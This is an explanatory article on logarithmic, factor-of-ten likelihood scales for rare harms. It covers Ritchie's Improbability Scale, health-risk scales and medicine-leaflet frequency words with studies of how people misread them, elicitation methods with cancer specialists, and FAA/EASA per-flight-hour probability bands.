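# Factor-of-ten likelihood scales for rare harms, and the everyday events used to explain them

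## What a factor-of-ten likelihood scale measures

A factor-of-ten likelihood scale sorts events into a small number of levels, each covering probabilities ten times smaller than the level above. One level might run from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 1,000, and the next from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000. Risk assessors in health, aviation and shipping use such scales for harms too rare or too poorly recorded for an exact probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposed one for harms from AI systems. Some scales also print a reference example beside each level, a familiar event such as a dice roll or a lottery win that shows how likely events at that level are.

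A likelihood scale for harms has to cover a very wide range. In *Risk language and dialects*, Calman and Royston (1997) put the chance of eventually dying of cancer above 1 in 10 and the yearly chance of being killed by lightning below 1 in 10 million. A percentage scale squeezes the small chances together near zero. If 0 to 100% were drawn along a metre stick, 1 in 100 would be one centimetre from the zero end, 1 in 1,000 would be one millimetre from it, and 1 in 100 million would be ten nanometres from it, too close to see. The same problem affected the Scottish study *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, in which people estimated the chance of triggering an avalanche on a slider that accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100. Anyone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to answer either zero or 1%, which is ten times too high.

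### Ritchie's Improbability Scale

Logarithms get round the squeeze by counting factors of ten instead of percentage points. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that equals it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and the logarithm of 1/1,000 is −3. Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, a short paper from the particle physics laboratory Fermilab, turned this into a score for the general public:

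IS = −log₁₀(p)

Here p is the probability of the event, and the minus sign makes the scores positive. An event that is certain to happen scores 0. Each additional point means an event is ten times less likely.

When rolling two dice, 6 of the 36 combinations add up to 7, so p is 1/6 and the score is 0.8. A birthday that falls tomorrow has a probability of 1/365 and a score of 2.6. That probability applies to a day picked at random, since a particular person's birthday either is tomorrow or isn't. Most of Ritchie's examples appear below with their odds.

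| Event | Probability | Counted per | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 with two dice | 1 in 6 | roll | 0.8 |
| Major Space Shuttle failure, as of 2000 | 1 in 200 | launch | 2.3 |
| Birthday tomorrow | 1 in 365 | day | 2.6 |
| Lightning strikes a given person in the US | 1 in 280,000 | year | 5.4 |
| Royal flush in five cards | about 1 in 650,000 | deal | 5.8 |
| Powerball jackpot, as of 2005 | about 1 in 125 million | drawing | 8.1 |
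| Supernova near enough to harm life on Earth | about 1 in 600 million | year | 8.8 |

Ritchie's main example was the Shuttle. In October 2000 Daniel Goldin, then the head of NASA, said the agency wanted to cut the chance of a major failure from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000 and eventually to 1 in 1,000,000. On the scale, those chances are 2.3, 4.0 and 6.0. Ritchie thought the public would almost certainly have understood the first figure by comparing it with the birthday example's 2.6. Ritchie may be right, but did not test the scale on any readers.

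The even spacing of the scores can also mislead. The Open University's *Communicating risk* shows that cutting a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 removes 90% of it, while the next factor of ten removes only 9% of the original amount. Among a million people facing the risk, the first step prevents 900 cases and the second prevents 90.

The odds of the everyday events used as examples can also change. The North Dakota Lottery now gives the odds of a Powerball jackpot as 1 in 292,201,338, and Fox Business' *Powerball jackpot soars to $905M, eighth-largest in game's history* (August 2026) gives the same figure, rounded. A jackpot therefore scores 8.5 and is less than half as likely as it was when Ritchie drew up the table.

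The scale has one very convenient property, which is that scores add. When two events are independent, meaning that neither has any bearing on the other, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums:

−log₁₀(p × q) = −log₁₀(p) − log₁₀(q)

Ritchie's example is being struck by lightning on one's birthday. Multiplying 1/365 by 1/280,000 gives about 1 in 102 million, and adding the corresponding scale values, 2.6 and 5.4, gives 8.0, which is the same answer. Even here, the two events are only roughly independent, because thunderstorms are more common in summer and a July birthday therefore carries more risk than a January one.

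For a harm with several steps, assuming that the steps are independent can be badly wrong. Suppose that a pump and its backup each fail on 1 day in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on a given day has a score of 4 + 4 = 8. But if the two pumps share a power supply, the backup might fail on 1 in 10 of the days when the main pump does. Then the score is 4 + 1 = 5, and the double failure is a thousand times more likely. The second number in the sum must therefore be the score for the conditional probability, which is the probability of the second step given that the first has happened.

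Other versions of the scale use the same logarithm with different conventions. Calman and Royston subtract the score from 10, so that 1 in 1,000 becomes a 7 and bigger numbers mean bigger risks. Engineers often apply the logarithm to the chance of failure and call the result "nines". By the formula in the AI Safety Book's *Nines of Reliability*, a system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines. Natural logarithms would work equally well in principle, but 1 in 1,000 would then score 6.9. The LessWrong forum discussion *logodds or logits* quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who rewrote a passage in natural logarithms and then reluctantly changed it back because people have a feel for powers of ten but not powers of e.

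### From a line to bands

Whole-number scores are the obvious places to divide the scale into bands. Scores from 1 to 2 cover likelihoods from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, scores from 2 to 3 cover 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and so on, so each band is one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) wide. A probability exactly on a boundary has to be assigned to one of the two adjacent bands. If it goes in the more likely one, 1 in 1,000 is in the same band as 1 in 500.

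The reason to use only whole numbers is that the evidence rarely supports anything finer. Calman and Royston observed that risk measurements are often accurate only to within an order of magnitude, so decimals suggest precision that the measurements lack. They would add a decimal where the data allow it, as for the yearly risk of death from cancer, which is 7.5 on their scale, or about 1 in 300. Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar argument for AI, where there is little or no historical record.

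The middle of the band from 1% to 10% is about 3.2%, or 1 in 32. It has a score of 1.5 on the logarithmic line, and 10 to the power −1.5 is 0.032. This is the geometric mean of the two ends, √(0.1 × 0.01). It is a factor of 3.2 from either end, so an assessor who uses it is wrong by at most that factor, provided the true value is in the band. Most people would first choose the ordinary average, 5.5% or about 1 in 18, which is less than a factor of two below the top of the band and more than a factor of five above the bottom.

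Suppose an assessor considers every position on the logarithmic line between scores of 1 and 2 equally likely. The average probability is then 3.9%, or 1 in 26, which is higher than the probability at the line's midpoint because larger values weigh more in an average. A total of expected deaths calculated from the midpoint would therefore be about a fifth too low.

A factor-of-ten scale does not distinguish between probabilities in the same band. It gives 1 in 11 and 1 in 99 the same level, although they differ ninefold, but gives 1 in 99 and 1 in 101 different levels. *Communicating risks using the Improbability Scale* (2010), an Eight to Late blog post about Ritchie's idea, includes an example close to a boundary. Of the vehicles registered in New South Wales in 2008, 0.97% had at least one accident that year. This scores 2.01, which is in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A figure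 of 1.0% would have been one band higher, although the risk is almost the same.

The uncertainty grows when an assessor multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If three steps each have a conditional probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, their product lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million, a range three bands wide. Even so, coarse logarithmic levels have an advantage over even steps on a percentage scale. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood band with a band for the severity of the harm to give a single rating. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argued that logarithmic axes separate hazards of very different size better than linear axes do.

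### Per what, and over how long

A score applies to an event specified in advance. Uppuluri's *Rare Events*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, illustrates this with a bridge hand. Any particular hand of 13 cards has a probability of 1 in 635,013,559,600, which is a score of 11.8, yet every deal produces some hand with that probability.

It also belongs to an exposure unit, which is whatever the probability counts per: one attempt, one flight hour, one person-year, one lifetime. Ritchie's table mixes several. On Ritchie's lightning figure and the current lottery odds, a single ticket is about a thousand times less likely to win the jackpot than its buyer is to meet a lightning bolt that year. But Powerball holds three drawings a week. Someone who buys one ticket for each makes 156 attempts a year, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 1.9 million, and the gap shrinks to a factor of seven.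 (Even the lightning figure is open to dispute: Wisakanto and colleagues place a yearly strike between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million.)

Converting from one unit to another takes one formula. The chance that something happens at least once in n independent tries is 1 minus the chance that it never happens:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small risks, multiplying the risk by the number of exposures gives nearly the exact total. jefftk (2021) compares three cases in *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities*. Two exposures to a one-in-a-million risk come to almost exactly two in a million. Two rolls of a die give a 31% chance of at least one 1, while multiplication gives 33%. Two coin flips give a 75% chance of at least one tail, while multiplication gives 100%. The shortcut also fails over many repetitions. In an example from Greenberg (2018), taking a 1% risk of death 200 times gives an 87% chance of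 dying, while multiplication gives 200%.

The time frame can therefore change the band. A harm with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year has about a 0.5% probability over five years and stays in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A harm at 1 in 300 a year starts in the same band but reaches about 1.7% over five years, which moves it up to the next band. The dividing line is roughly 1 in 500 a year. Extending the time frame from one year to five lowers the score by 0.7, so a harm stays in its band only if it starts in the least likely 30% of that band, measured on the logarithmic scale.

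Longer periods change the likelihood more. Calman and Royston put the risk of death from regular smoking at about 1 in 200 in a year and nearer 1 in 4 over a lifetime, two bands apart. An assessment that omits the period can be off by that much even if all its numbers are correct. The AI framework of Wisakanto and colleagues needs care on this point because its likelihood table gives the odds per attempt, while its assessment log includes a period, such as one year or five years.

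Engineers usually start from a rate, such as 1 failure per 10,000 reactor-years. Uppuluri notes that multiplying the rate by time can approximate a probability only when the time is short. A fleet of 400 reactors running for 25 years would accumulate 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of at least one failure is 63%. An event can be very rare per unit and still be more likely than not across all the units exposed to it.

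All of these conversions assume that the risk stays the same from one try to the next and that the tries are independent. Greenberg mentions weak swimmers, whose risk per swim falls as they improve. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a subtler problem that arises when nobody knows the yearly risk. Suppose that the chance of some disaster is the same every year, but that 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 seem equally plausible values for it. Over 50 years, the higher rate makes disaster almost certain and the lower one gives about a 5% chance, so the overall chance is 52%. Treating each year as a separate coin flip at the average rate, about 5%, gives 92% instead, because it ignores the fact that each year without a disaster is evidence for the lower rate.

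A reader commenting on the same post raises a further objection, about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. Most of Ord's total comes from AI, which the reader calls a "step risk rather than a state risk". A state risk lasts as long as some condition does. The risk of nuclear war, for example, lasts as long as countries have nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a single transition. If AI is a step risk, it makes little sense to spread Ord's figure evenly over a hundred years or extend it to a second hundred.

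### The two jobs of a reference example

Ritchie uses dice and birthdays to explain probabilities that scientists have already calculated. If a scientist has calculated that an event scores 5.8, comparing it to a royal flush helps readers grasp how small its probability is. The Open University offers other comparisons for one in a million, such as 30 seconds in a year and one centimetre in 10.3 kilometres. A badly chosen comparison may confuse readers, but it doesn't change the scientist's number.

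An assessor with a blank form, by contrast, has no number yet and goes down the list of examples, asking whether the harm seems more or less likely than each. This is elicitation, a procedure for getting people to state their probabilities, and here the examples help produce the answer. An example in the wrong band can therefore cause an error in the assessment. So can anchoring, people's tendency to shift their answers towards a number or example they saw beforehand.

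A scale's success in communicating risks is poor evidence that it will help people estimate them. Before 2015, researchers had systematically studied risk ladders, which list comparison risks in order of likelihood, only as a way of communicating risks. *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) reports three experiments that asked people for estimates instead. People gave very different estimates depending on whether the form asked for "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and neither a ladder nor a set of comparison risks reduced that difference. The estimates also agreed no better with the same people's ratings on other kinds of scale. The comparisons did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, with less change for more common ones, which makes them useful for assessing rare harms.

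## Health-risk scales, and whether familiar comparisons help people read them

Officials and doctors who warn the public about a hazard usually have a number for the risk, but "1 in 10,000" means little to most people. Several of them therefore built scales that compare each level of risk to something familiar. Kenneth Calman, then England's chief medical officer, proposed one of these scales with Geoff Royston in 1997.

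### Streets, kitchens and Russian roulette

Calman and Royston's first comparison used distance. They asked readers to imagine picking one stick at random from a long line of one-metre sticks, only one of which is marked. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, the line is a kilometre long. For 1 in a million, it stretches from London to John O'Groats, in the far north of Scotland, and for 1 in a billion, it goes 25 times round the equator. The image shows how fast the numbers grow, but a billion sticks are not much easier to picture than a billion of anything else.

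They also suggested using communities, whose sizes also go up in rough factors of ten. A street has around 100 people, a small town 10,000 and a large country 100 million. A risk of 1 in 100 becomes "one per street", because a harm with that probability would affect about one person in a street. The table below puts some of these levels next to the yearly risks of death that Calman and Royston listed.

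| Score | Risk | One person per | Yearly risk of death near this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 100 | street | Any cause |
| 7 | 1 in 1,000 | village | Any cause, at age 40 (1 in 850) |
| 6 | 1 in 10,000 | small town | Road accident (1 in 8,000) |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | large town | Murder |
| 4 | 1 in 1 million | large city or county | |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | region | Lightning |

Comparing risks with the sizes of communities also gave the scale a natural zero, because a 1 in 10 billion risk would probably harm nobody on Earth. Calman and Royston put "normal" risks between 5 and 9 and thought that risks below 5 were very unlikely to affect anyone in the reader's own area.

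"One per street" is an average. More than a third of streets would have no cases that year, and people living there could easily decide that the figure is wrong.

Calman and Royston left out the severity of the harm to keep the tool simple. They also knew that risk comparisons cause arguments, particularly when an official uses one to insist that people must accept a new risk because they already live with a bigger one. They used comparisons only to give a feeling for the size of a risk. It was still unclear whether the scale did this, and they wrote that its value depended entirely on tests that had yet to be done.

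John Paling, a consultant who trains doctors in risk communication, chose a reference example for his scale that implies a judgement about what risk is acceptable. According to Medical Algorithms, a clinical reference site, a risk of 1 in a million scores 0 on the scale, each factor of ten adds or removes a point, and certainty scores 6. The levels at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million are both called "home base". They represent the risk of accidental death or serious injury at home, which most people accept without trying to reduce it further. A surgeon can mark an operation's risks on the scale, such as infection, heavy bleeding or death from the anaesthetic, so the patient can see how far each one is from home base.

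In *Strategies to help patients understand risks*, Paling (2003) argued for such visual aids on the grounds that probabilities are only data until patients see them in a context that gives them meaning. Paling considered this most important for patients who struggle with numbers. But Paling recommended the aids from practical experience, and called for more research into how they affect understanding.

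Home base also needs a stated time period. According to the maths magazine Plus, 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales died of accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes in 2008. That is about 1 in a million per day, which is in home base, and about 1 in 3,000 per year, which is two and a half levels above Paling's zero. A patient who compares the risk of an operation with "the risk at home" could be thinking of either the daily or the yearly risk.

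The statistician Frank Duckworth built a risk scale from 0 to 8 after Adrian Smith, then president of the Royal Statistical Society, called in 1996 for a national "riskometer" on which people could compare new risks with familiar ones. According to World Wide Words' *Riskometer*, 0 stands for safety, at least to the extent of surviving for a year, and 8 for Russian roulette with every chamber loaded. The Brookston Beer Bulletin, a blog, lists an ordinary game of Russian roulette at 7.2. That figure shows that the level is 8 plus the base-10 logarithm of the chance of death, since the chance is 1 in 6 and the logarithm of 1/6 is about −0.8.

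*The Quantification of Personal Risk*, Ciren Science's report of a lecture by Duckworth, explains that scores for other activities counted reduced life expectancy and quality of life as well as probability, over a whole lifetime where that made sense. A 100-mile car journey scored 0.3, a 1,000-mile flight 1.7, an accidental fall 5.5 and a 40-year career in deep-sea fishing 6.4. Duckworth used these examples for the same reason as Smith. If people accept risks up to about 5.5, then eating British beef during the 1996 BSE ("mad cow disease") scare, at about 2, was well within what they accept.

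Some of the entries are hard to interpret. The blog's list gives dying while vacuuming and dying while washing up a score of 5.5, the same as a lifetime of car travel. As a plain probability, 5.5 would be about 1 in 300, which is hard to believe for vacuuming unless it includes every death that happens to occur while the vacuum cleaner is running. In the lecture, Duckworth also used survey answers to give a score of 7.3, which would be about 1 in 5, to a suicide bomber setting off a nuclear explosion in a major western city within ten years. This is probably the chance that the explosion happens, since one person's chance of dying in it could hardly be that high, whereas everything else on the scale is a personal risk.

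The public received the scale poorly. World Wide Words reports that people didn't understand the logarithmic steps, so level 4 seemed too close to level 6, although the risks differ a hundredfold. Many women objected that most of the examples were male activities such as rock climbing and deep-sea fishing. This second complaint is about usefulness as well as fairness, because an example can only help people who have some feel for the activity.

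These scales also differ from one another, so knowing one would not have helped anyone read another. The mathematics writer John Allen Paulos proposed another, the Death Risk Index, which The Independent describes as the logarithm of the number of participants per death per year. Lower numbers mean more danger, with driving at 3.7 and lightning at 6.7.

| Scale | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
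|---|---|---|---|
| Calman and Royston | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Paling | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Duckworth (immediate death) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Paulos (yearly death) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A score of 4 can therefore mean 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

### The words on medicine leaflets

The health-risk scale that reached the most people uses no familiar comparisons. In 1995 a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences proposed five frequency bands for the side effects of medicines, and in 1998 the European Commission recommended them, with a name for each, for the leaflet inside the packet. A side effect is "very common" if it occurs in more than 1 in 10 patients, "common" from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, "uncommon" from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, "rare" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and "very rare" below that. Each band spans a factor of ten except the lowest, which extends to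 zero.

*People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017) points out that the words were chosen without empirical evidence that patients understood them this way, yet they appeared in 76% of the leaflets for the 50 medicines that pharmacists in England and Wales dispensed most often in 2012.

In the first tests, people misjudged the risks that the scale's words were meant to convey. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reports four studies in which more than 750 people estimated the chance of a side effect from either a word or a number. Those given a word grossly overestimated it. In *Communicating risk of medication side effects*, Berry, Knapp and Raynor (2003) gave nearly 500 members of the public a realistic fictional story about visiting a doctor and getting a prescription. In their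 first experiment, people in all three age groups who read "very common" gave much higher estimates than people who read a comparable number. In the second, which used "common" and "rare", only 7 of the 180 participants gave an estimate inside the official range.

People might be more careful about a drug they actually take, so for *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry recruited 120 patients at heart clinics in two Leeds hospitals. All were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Each patient read about one side effect, either constipation (which occurs in 2.5% of users) or pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas (0.04%). Half read the official word for how common it was, and half read the number. They then wrote down, as a percentage, how likely they were to get the side effect.

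| Side effect | True rate | Average answer from the word | Average answer from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Both words produced average answers in the "very common" band of the five-level scale. For "rare", the average answer was 18%. Knapp and colleagues describe this as 18 times the top of the intended band, but the top of that band is 0.1%, so it is 180 times.

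Patients who read numbers did much better than those who read words, but after reading "4 out of 10,000" they still gave an average answer of 2.1%, about fifty times too high. Some of this error may come from the averaging. Each group had 30 patients, so two answers of 30% would bring the average to 2% even if everyone else answered zero. Asking for a percentage may also have discouraged answers below 1%, the same difficulty as with the slider in the Scottish avalanche study, though Knapp and colleagues had found in earlier work that telling people they could go below 1% made no significant difference. Both problems also apply to the patients who read words, so they don't explain the gap between the two groups. The patients had also been taking their statin for a median of six months, and some probably answered partly from their own experience.

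Webster and colleagues asked 1,003 adults in England how many people out of 10,000 would get a side effect described by each word, and counted how many answers fell in each official band. For mild side effects such as headache, 84% correctly put "very common" above 1 in 10, but 81% wrongly put "common" there too. The answers for the low-risk words were also nearly identical to one another. Most people took these words to mean between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so they greatly overestimated the risks meant by "rare" and "very rare".

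Readers sorted the five levels into two, which Webster and colleagues call "likely" and "not likely". The same two clusters appeared when the researchers tried other wording, using grades of "likely" and grades of "chance". Readers also gave lower estimates when the side effect was severe, such as a seizure, so the meaning of a likelihood word depended partly on how bad the harm was. People using a risk matrix have to rate likelihood and severity separately, which requires a likelihood word to mean the same thing however severe the harm is.

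In two experiments reported in *Interpretation of recommended risk terms* (Berry, Holden and Bersellini, 2004), doctors also overestimated the risks described by both the European words and six words proposed by Calman, though they were closer than lay people on Calman's words. European guidance now recommends printing the number next to the word, but Webster and colleagues cite research in which people who saw both still gave higher estimates than people who saw only the number, so the word apparently still misleads people.

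### Reading the logarithmic steps

Numbers on a logarithmic scale avoid the vocabulary problem, but readers have to remember that each step up multiplies the risk by ten. The Open University warns students in *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* that a chart of the yearly risks of death is "a little challenging" to read for this reason. IMI PROTECT's *Introduction to risk ladders and risk scales*, from a European project on the safety of medicines, cites 2012 work by Dolan that linked risk ladders to inaccurate and inconsistent readings when people weighed the benefits and risks of treatments. The project attributes this mainly to the difficulty of reading values on logarithmic scales.

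The same project was more favourable to Calman and Royston's community comparisons. IMI PROTECT's *Community Risk Scale* suggests that people may understand the scale easily because towns and countries are the same kind of thing and differ only in size, but it still recommends teaching users how the logarithmic steps work. This assessment did not test the scale, and Knapp and colleagues listed community scales among the ideas that still needed a clinical trial.

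Many risk ladders include everyday risks, such as driving or taking a bath. IMI PROTECT notes that designers often give no reason for choosing these examples. It is also unclear how the risk of taking a bath is relevant to a decision about a drug. To justify their choice of examples, designers would need to know which kinds of comparison change what people understand.

### Kunreuther's chemical plants

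Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) ran a set of experiments on whether familiar comparisons help people read risks, reported in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*. They told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether their responses changed with the probability. A reader who understands the numbers should feel much safer near a plant with a risk of 1 in 10 million than near one with a risk of 1 in 100,000.

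The amount people will pay for insurance should depend on the probability of the loss, so it can show whether they distinguish between risks of different sizes. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) reports that people were willing to pay the same average amount to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. They were also willing to pay roughly the same amount for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

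The second result is more surprising. People offered about the same amount for risks of 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000, which are two bands apart on a factor-of-ten scale. For a $100,000 loss, the fair premium, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is about $154 at the higher risk and about $1.50 at the lower one. Most people would notice that difference in a bill. It would be easier to understand if people didn't distinguish between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, where the fair premiums are only $1 and one cent.

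The explanation that Kunreuther and colleagues favour depends on each participant having seen only one of the probabilities. The psychologist Christopher Hsee calls a quantity "evaluable" if people can tell whether it is large or small without comparing it to anything. Most people find a temperature of 35°C evaluable, but not a risk of 1 in 100,000. That risk just seems small, and so does 1 in 10 million to someone who sees only that figure. As Sunstein says, most educated people who saw the two together would know which was worse.

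Even when people see several probabilities together, they may not respond in proportion to the differences between them. Sunstein describes an earlier study of fatal risks in which the same people considered several probabilities, and more than 40% of them would pay no more for a much larger reduction in risk. In another study, people offered only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although a proportional response would have been three times as much. They could presumably see that 12 is more than 4, but they lacked a sense of how much the difference mattered.

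Some people treat a small probability as zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes laboratory experiments on insurance and warranties in which many participants bid zero, apparently because they saw the chance of a loss as too small to worry about. It also describes the chemical industry before the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, when firms judged such an accident so unlikely that they gave it no attention. Above some threshold, Sunstein adds, people instead pay far more than the risk is worth.

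Whether people round a risk down can also depend on the unit of exposure. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. Over 40,000 trips, that comes to 1%.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found that when people had only an ambiguous idea of a risk, worry was much more important than subjective probability in determining what they would pay for insurance. Making the ambiguous probability a thousand times larger had almost no effect on the amount.

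A great deal of context did help in the chemical plant experiments. Kunreuther and colleagues compared the plants with other risks, such as fatal car accidents, to see whether lay people could judge which plants were safer. They concluded that people need fairly rich information, especially comparison scenarios that have a place on the probability scale and remind people of how risks have felt to them. For instance, a driver knows how a routine trip to the shops feels and how a night drive on ice feels. If the probability of each is known, the driver can judge which is more like living near the plant.

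Dice and playing cards meet only half of this requirement. Their odds are exact, but few people have felt in danger from a dice roll or a hand of cards. Lotteries do evoke feelings, but mostly hope. Sunstein quotes a department store manager in the queue for a lottery with odds of 1 in 76 million, who told the *Washington Post*, "It's just a number. I'll win." Games of chance may still work as reference examples, but the results from the chemical plants don't directly support a scale that relies on them.

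Feelings can also distort a comparison. Calman and Royston noted that people react more strongly to hazards they dread or that seem unknown. Most people don't see driving that way, so another risk with the same probability may feel quite different. Kunreuther and colleagues wanted people to notice differences between probabilities, which a person can do while being wrong about both. Estimating a probability from scratch is harder still, and examples may change the estimate. In a 2022 survey about human extinction, answers were far lower when reference examples were given.

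Sunstein also questions what people say they would pay. In a real market, some buyers notice small differences in risk, and they can move the price for everyone. Car prices, for example, vary with the probability of serious harm in an accident. People's survey answers may therefore be less sensitive to risk than market prices are. A risk assessment usually has no such market to correct it and has to rely on the answers on the form.

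### Lotteries for cancer specialists

Risk assessors usually question experts, who know more about the hazard than lay people but may have no more practice in stating probabilities. One established method, the reference lottery, does not require them to name a number. It works like a reference example with adjustable odds.

An interviewer can find a doctor's probability that a patient's tumour has spread to the liver by offering a choice between two imaginary bets with the same prize. One pays if the tumour has spread, and the other pays if a ball taken blindly from an urn of 100 is red. If the doctor prefers the urn bet when there are 30 red balls but the tumour bet when there are 10, the interviewer tries 20 and keeps adjusting the number until the doctor has no preference. Because the prizes are equal, the doctor's choice depends only on the chances, so the share of red balls at that point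 is the doctor's probability.

van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, tried lotteries with two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The researchers were building a computer model to help choose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus, the tube between the throat and the stomach. The full model needed almost 3,000 probabilities, and the part that they worked on first needed about 1,000. Most were conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a tumour of a certain shape and length has grown to a certain depth. The disease is uncommon in the Netherlands, patient records were too few, and the medical literature gave hardly any usable figures. That left the two doctors' own knowledge.

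The doctors often found the lotteries very hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical. It is uncomfortable to ask an oncologist to bet, even hypothetically, on whether a patient's cancer has spread. The lotteries were also slow. At five minutes each, 1,000 probabilities would take more than 80 hours of the specialists' time.

The urn is harder to use for rare events. For a probability near 1 in 10,000, it needs 10,000 balls, one of them red, and the doctor must say whether drawing the red ball is more or less likely than the event. This requires comparing two very small probabilities, which most people in the insurance experiments could not do.

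The doctors also had trouble with other standard methods. Van der Gaag and colleagues asked them to picture 100 patients with the same characteristics and say how many would have some further feature. The doctors found this demanding or impossible because they had never seen 100 such patients. A plain line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1 gave them too little guidance, and when they had to mark several answers on the same line, they tended to space the marks out to make them look nice.

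In the simpler method that finally worked, each question was a short description of a patient in ordinary words, next to a vertical scale with both numbers and verbal labels, from "certain" through "fifty-fifty" to "impossible". The doctors answered 150 to 200 questions an hour and found the method much easier than any they had used before. The descriptions often reminded them of patients they had treated, which is close to what Kunreuther and colleagues recommended for lay people. The researchers spent about ten hours preparing the descriptions for each two-hour interview, so the method saved the doctors effort partly by moving work to the researchers.

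Quick, comfortable answers are not necessarily accurate, and van der Gaag and colleagues intended them as first estimates. They planned to find out which probabilities most affected the model's results and refine those later. They also used an ordinary percentage scale, which has no room near the bottom to separate 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

Even here, the label "improbable" caused some trouble. The researchers had found in earlier studies that people use the word for a chance of about 15%, so they placed the label there. But oncologists hardly ever say "impossible", least of all to patients, and use "improbable" for things that almost never happen. The two specialists read the label as 5% or less.

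## Aviation and shipping scales built on operating experience

Aircraft engineers use the word "improbable" even more strictly than the Dutch cancer specialists did. They call a failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen to any plane of a given type in all the years that type flies. Regulators in aviation and shipping explain most of their likelihood levels in terms of numbers of planes or ships and years of service, so an assessor can compare a level with the industry's records.

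### One in a billion per flight hour

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives guidance on the systems of large passenger planes, such as hydraulics and flight controls. Engineers first decide how severe the effects of a failure would be, and that severity sets the failure's maximum average probability per flight hour. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, agreed on the guidance's terms, so the same probability bands apply in the US and Europe.

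| Band | Probability per flight hour | How often the FAA expects it | Worst failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | At least once in the life of each plane | Minor (slightly more work for the crew) |
| Remote | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | Several times across a number of planes | Major (possible injuries) |
| Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 billion | A few times across all planes of the type | Hazardous (a few serious or fatal injuries) |
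| Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion or less | Never, across all planes of the type | Catastrophic (multiple deaths, usually with loss of the plane) |

Each of the first three bands covers a factor of 100 rather than ten, and the last has no lower limit. The FAA also allows some slack at the boundaries, so a calculated figure up to three times the one-in-a-billion limit can still pass. The width does little harm because engineers only have to show that each failure's probability is below its limit, and don't use the bands to rank failures.

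The descriptions fit the numbers fairly well. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 planes of one type and each flies for 50,000 hours, the fleet flies 50 million hours in all. A failure at 1 in 100,000 per hour would happen at least once to about four planes in ten. At 1 in 10 million, it would happen about five times in the whole fleet, and at 1 in 1 billion, it would have a 5% chance of ever happening. With ten times as many planes, that chance rises to 39%, and "never" becomes a poor description.

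The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde, and the FAA gives its history. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents, which made 1 per 10 million hours a reasonable limit for all system faults together. But nobody could tell whether a design met that limit without analysing every system on the plane and adding up the results, which was too much work. The regulators therefore assumed that a plane has no more than 100 failure conditions (faults or combinations of faults) that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

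10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

All three inputs are round numbers, and the third is little more than a guess. *AMJ 25.1309*, the older European guidance, says that the 100 conditions are assumed "arbitrarily". If a plane had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, system faults alone would cause as many accidents as all causes together did in the 1960s. Even with 100 conditions, five catastrophic accidents would be expected in the imaginary fleet above, although each individual condition would probably never occur.

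The FAA has kept these values, which are not accident-rate goals, because planes designed under the guidance have proved acceptably safe in service, rather than for how the values were derived. That record is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it can't show how much of the safety is due to the number. The same guidance also requires that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, and relies heavily on engineering judgement. A calculated probability below 1 in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

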